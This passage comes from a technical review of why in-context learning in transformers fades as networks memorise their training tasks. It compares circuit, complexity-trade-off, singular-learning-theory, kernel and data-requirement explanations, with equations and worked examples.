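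The researchers chose these values to produce the behaviour, so the simulations show only that such ingredients are sufficient to produce it. Better evidence comes from their test of a prediction that in-context learning should last if the data make it as accurate as memory in the long run. They suspected that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of a character, while memory could link each drawing to a fixed label. To remove this disadvantage, they made the relevant image in the context an exact copy of the query.

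With exact copies, in-context learning lasted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer network from the original transience experiments, although the comparison network hadn't completely lost it by the end either. Exact copies make in-context learning more accurate and faster to acquire. But even without them, it appeared before the memorised solution, so speed alone doesn't explain why it lasted.

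These results may hold only for networks without MLPs. In one run with MLPs and only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then returned. The researchers therefore avoided claims about which strategy such networks end up using.

### Simple solutions first

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues left circuits out of their explanation. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, they treat training as a process of weighing two hypotheses, the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. The network's output is a weighted average of the two, and the log odds in favour of memorising are

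η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity:

ΔK = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing each predictor's code and stored data and taking the smallest size. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

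The equation assumes that loss falls as a power of the amount of training, so each new step adds less evidence than the one before, and that networks start with a preference for simple solutions. Other research supports both assumptions, but the exact form of the complexity penalty is more speculative.

Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, the memorising predictor's loss is lower by 0.02 nats, and the complexity penalty is 6. Then η is 0.02 × √N − 6:

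| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Log odds | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 90,000 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 250,000 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

The simpler predictor leads at first because there is little evidence against it. The penalty stays the same while the evidence accumulates, so the memorising predictor eventually overtakes it. The halfway point comes after

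N* = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

steps. More tasks take more space to store, which raises the penalty. They also make the two predictors more alike, which shrinks the difference in loss. If the penalty doubles and the difference in loss halves, N* rises from 90,000 to 1.44 million steps, or 16 times as many.

### How well the equation fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the equation on three problems: estimating the mix of balls in an urn from draws, linear regression, and labelling items. They fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of transformers trained for different lengths of time on different numbers of tasks. They repeated this with other context lengths, task dimensions and MLP widths, for 72 sets of conditions in all. On average, the equation explained 97 per cent of the variation in the regression outputs. Its average agreement with the transformers was 0.92 in labelling, and the average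 rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn problem.

The fit is impressive for an equation with three adjustable numbers. But the equation mainly had to locate the boundary between two predictors, because the researchers supplied both in exact form and most of the transformers behaved much like one or the other. The researchers also fitted only the transformers' outputs on training tasks, although the fading matters most on new tasks.

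The prediction about timing is a harder test. In the urn problem, the time to reach the halfway point grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as predicted. The last two measurements departed from the predicted curve because the transformers memorised more slowly than expected. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the time grew only as about the square root of the number of tasks. However, they measured when a transformer came closest to ridge regression, which happens before the halfway point.

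Transformers with wider MLPs memorised more tasks. The equation could match this only with a smaller β, which fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the penalty on complexity is weaker in larger networks. But β is fitted to the results, so it describes the effect without explaining it, and it doesn't explain why longer vectors slowed the fading in the original transience experiments. Longer vectors may reduce interference between strategies, while wider MLPs mainly add room for memories. Varying both in the same network would test this.

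### Measuring complexity inside the network

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, arrived at a similar trade-off from singular learning theory. This is a branch of statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many different weights can give the same predictions. It gives the log odds in favour of memorising as approximately

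n × ΔL − Δλ × ln n

where n is the number of examples. Δλ is the difference between the two solutions' local learning coefficients, which roughly count how many weights each solution effectively uses. In this equation, the complexity penalty grows with the data, but more slowly than the evidence does. If ΔL is 0.01 and Δλ is 10, the log odds are −59 after 1,000 examples and +8 after 10,000.

When two-layer transformers were trained on 16 to 128 eight-dimensional regression tasks, their error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and later rose again. With 362 or more tasks, the transformers approached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended.

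They estimated the learning coefficient by moving a trained network's weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rose. As the theory requires, the coefficient of memorising networks increased with the number of tasks. It overtook that of ridge-like networks at about the smallest number of tasks at which networks temporarily approached ridge regression. But it unexpectedly stopped increasing beyond 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks had memorised their tasks incompletely.

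Carroll and colleagues measure the complexity of the network itself, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues measure that of a computer program that makes the same predictions. Carroll's group therefore can't measure a solution that no trained network has reached, and their account remains qualitative. It also comes from a theory of Bayesian inference, which ordinary training only resembles. Taken literally, the equation implies that a model always ends up memorising, and they don't know why their transformers trained on many tasks never did.

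### Generalising as unfinished memorising

In both equations, the generalising and memorising solutions compete. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the generalising predictor is approximately a simple part of the memorising one. If so, a network would pass through the generalising predictor while learning to memorise.

They studied kernel regression on the same linear-regression problem. A kernel method compares a new prompt with the training prompts using a fixed measure of similarity, and training only determines how much each comparison counts. It therefore has no feature learning, which is the development of new internal representations during training. The kernels they chose learn simple polynomials of the prompt before complicated ones:

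1. The degree-one part applies the average of the training tasks to the query.
2. The degree-three part multiplies each example's input by its target and by the query, then adds up the results. This comes close to ridge regression when there are many examples.
3. Parts of higher degree pull the answer towards the nearest training task.

The one-dimensional regression example from earlier shows why this order produces generalisation. It has two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, and a noise variance of 0.25. After one example with x = 1 and target y, the memorising predictor's estimate of w is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve. The straight line that best fits this curve over the training prompts is 0.8y, which is also the generalising predictor's estimate.

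| Target y | Memorising estimate of w | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

So a model that has learned only the straight part of the curve handles new tasks sensibly, even though it has trained on only two. The line depends on the mean and variance of the training tasks, which here match those of the Gaussian distribution that the generalising predictor is based on. The bends depend on higher-order statistics, such as kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies far from its centre. A Gaussian is fully described by its mean and covariance, but any finite set of tasks has further structure, which a model has to learn to memorise the set.

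With several dimensions and a short context, the match is approximate. The degree-three part captures a fraction L / (L + D + 1) of the generalising solution, where L is the number of examples and D the number of dimensions. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, that fraction is 64 per cent.

Turnbull and Simon confirmed the sequence in a network with a fixed, random first layer. Between about 100,000 and a million training prompts, error on new tasks fell as the network learned the degree-three part. The error rose again after about 10 million prompts. In another experiment, they used only four tasks in three dimensions, and the tasks had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly and had still not memorised the four tasks after a billion prompts.

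### Changing the tasks without changing their number

The theory implies that the statistics of the training tasks matter more than the number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon tested this on ordinary 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. Each transformer trained on one of three sets of 256 regression tasks, all with the same mean and covariance. The tasks in one set were otherwise ordinary Gaussian draws. The other two sets were symmetric, which removes all odd-order statistics such as skewness. The fourth-order statistic, which is used to calculate kurtosis, was 0.3 times that of its original Gaussian set in one symmetric set and zero in the other.

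All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on ordinary tasks began to memorise earliest, the one trained on tasks with reduced kurtosis began later, and the one trained on tasks with kurtosis removed kept generalising until training ended. This is good evidence that the number of tasks does not directly set when in-context learning fades. More tasks usually delay fading, but they also make the task set look more Gaussian.

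In these experiments, a learner without trained circuits can generalise to new regression tasks and later lose that ability, so feature learning is inessential to both effects in that setting. Transformers may still rely on circuits, and Singh and colleagues identified the attention heads whose change made their network switch strategies. Regression also suits a fixed kernel unusually well, because the examples always occupy the same positions and a simple polynomial nearly solves the problem. An induction head has to find a matching token anywhere in a text, which could be much harder without learned features. Turnbull and Simon restrict their analysis to linear regression and say that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient.

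### How much data memorising takes

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) predicts from the data alone when memorising will begin, which none of the explanations above does. The prediction is for documents about a fixed set of topics, the same problem as the urns. Each topic assigns a probability to each of K possible tokens, and each document draws its tokens from a single topic. The in-context predictor counts each token and adds 1 to each count, as with the Markov chains.

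Suppose there are M topics and N training documents of T tokens each. A topic then has about NT/M tokens of training data. Estimating K − 1 independent probabilities from m tokens costs about (K − 1)/(2m) nats of extra loss. Replacing m with NT/M gives the amount by which the best possible learner still falls short of the memorising predictor:

excess loss ≈ M(K − 1) / (2NT)

which is close to MK/(2NT) for a large vocabulary. Memorising therefore becomes worthwhile when the number of training tokens, NT, exceeds roughly MK, the number of probabilities to learn.

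Counting is much easier to learn because turning counts into predictions takes about K² weights, however many topics there are. According to the theory, counting appears after about K² / (2TG) documents, where G is how much it lowers the average loss per token, in nats, compared with guessing.

With 32 possible tokens, 512 topics and 128 tokens per document, G is about 0.2, so counting should appear after about 20 documents and memorising after about 128. With ten times as many topics, memorising would take about 1,280 documents, but counting would still take about 20. With fewer than about 80 topics, memorising should no longer appear clearly later than counting, so there might be no period of in-context learning.

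One-block transformers followed these predictions closely, with no fitted constants. When the researchers plotted loss against NT/(MK), the curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided, and error on new topics rose at the same point. But the researchers searched extensively for the best training settings, so a poorly tuned transformer might need more data.

This result is about the number of different documents, and each transformer's results come from the point in training at which it did best on held-out documents. It shows which solution a given dataset can support. Cagnetta and Christensen leave open how a network moves between solutions as it keeps training.

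They also object to the word "memorising" and prefer "specialised", because the predictor that eventually dominates stores the topics rather than the training documents, so it handles new documents on those topics well. The objection is reasonable for this problem and for regression, but it applies less to networks that learn a fixed label for each character.

### Where the explanations conflict

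| Explanation | Main assumption | Distinctive prediction | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared circuits | memory ends up slightly more accurate and uses some of the same parts | in-context learning lasts if the data make it equally accurate | Omniglot characters |
| Loss against complexity | networks prefer simple solutions at first | the time to fading grows faster than the number of tasks | urns, regression, labelling |
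| Unfinished memorising | networks learn simple parts of a function first | fading depends on higher-order statistics of the tasks | regression |
| Data requirements | the learner makes the best use of its data | fading begins when training tokens outnumber the probabilities to learn | topic documents |

The explanations differ on whether learning to generalise is a step towards memorising. If the generalising predictor is part of the memorising one, a network can't learn to memorise without learning to generalise. In the Omniglot network, however, blocking in-context learning barely affected the hybrid strategy. This may be because the tasks differ. A network can recall a memorised label without matching images, but a network that has memorised regression tasks must still use the examples to work out which task it faces.

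An experiment on regression supports the idea that memorising builds on the generalising solution. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained three-block transformers until they overfitted their training tasks. They then removed all of a layer's weights except the components in the directions that affected the output most, on average over the data. Doing this to the second block's MLP recovered about half the performance on new tasks that the transformers had lost since their peak, but made them worse at the training tasks. Doing it to the same block's attention layer only made performance worse.

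Much of the generalising solution was therefore still present alongside the memorised one. This is consistent with memorisation adding corrections to the generalising solution, though a weighted average of two predictors could give the same result. Singh's small network had no MLPs to store such corrections, which may be why its attention heads had to change instead.

The explanations also differ on whether in-context learning must fade. Cagnetta and Christensen call the fading inevitable as data grow, unless something limits the network's size or training. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, but Gibson and colleagues estimated that their transformer would never memorise its training chains if there were more than several thousand. These claims are compatible if the transformer's capacity sets that threshold. Training transformers of several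 sizes for much longer would test this, because a threshold set by capacity should rise with size. The experiment with exact copies suggests that in-context learning needn't fade at all when memorising offers no advantage.

The clearest test would extend the transformer experiment with 256 tasks. A program for the memorising predictor has to store all 256 vectors of the ordinary set, but only 128 of a symmetric set, because it can get the rest by reversing signs. The complexity penalty should therefore be smaller for symmetric sets. If the difference in training loss is about the same, Wurgaft and colleagues' equation predicts that transformers trained on symmetric sets will memorise sooner. They actually memorised later or not at all, as Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts.

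A smaller advantage from memorising could also cause the delay, so one would have to calculate how much memorising lowers the training loss on each set. If the reductions are nearly equal, program length is the wrong measure of complexity for these transformers. One could then measure the learning coefficients of transformers that had memorised each set, to see whether Carroll's version of the trade-off explains the delay better.
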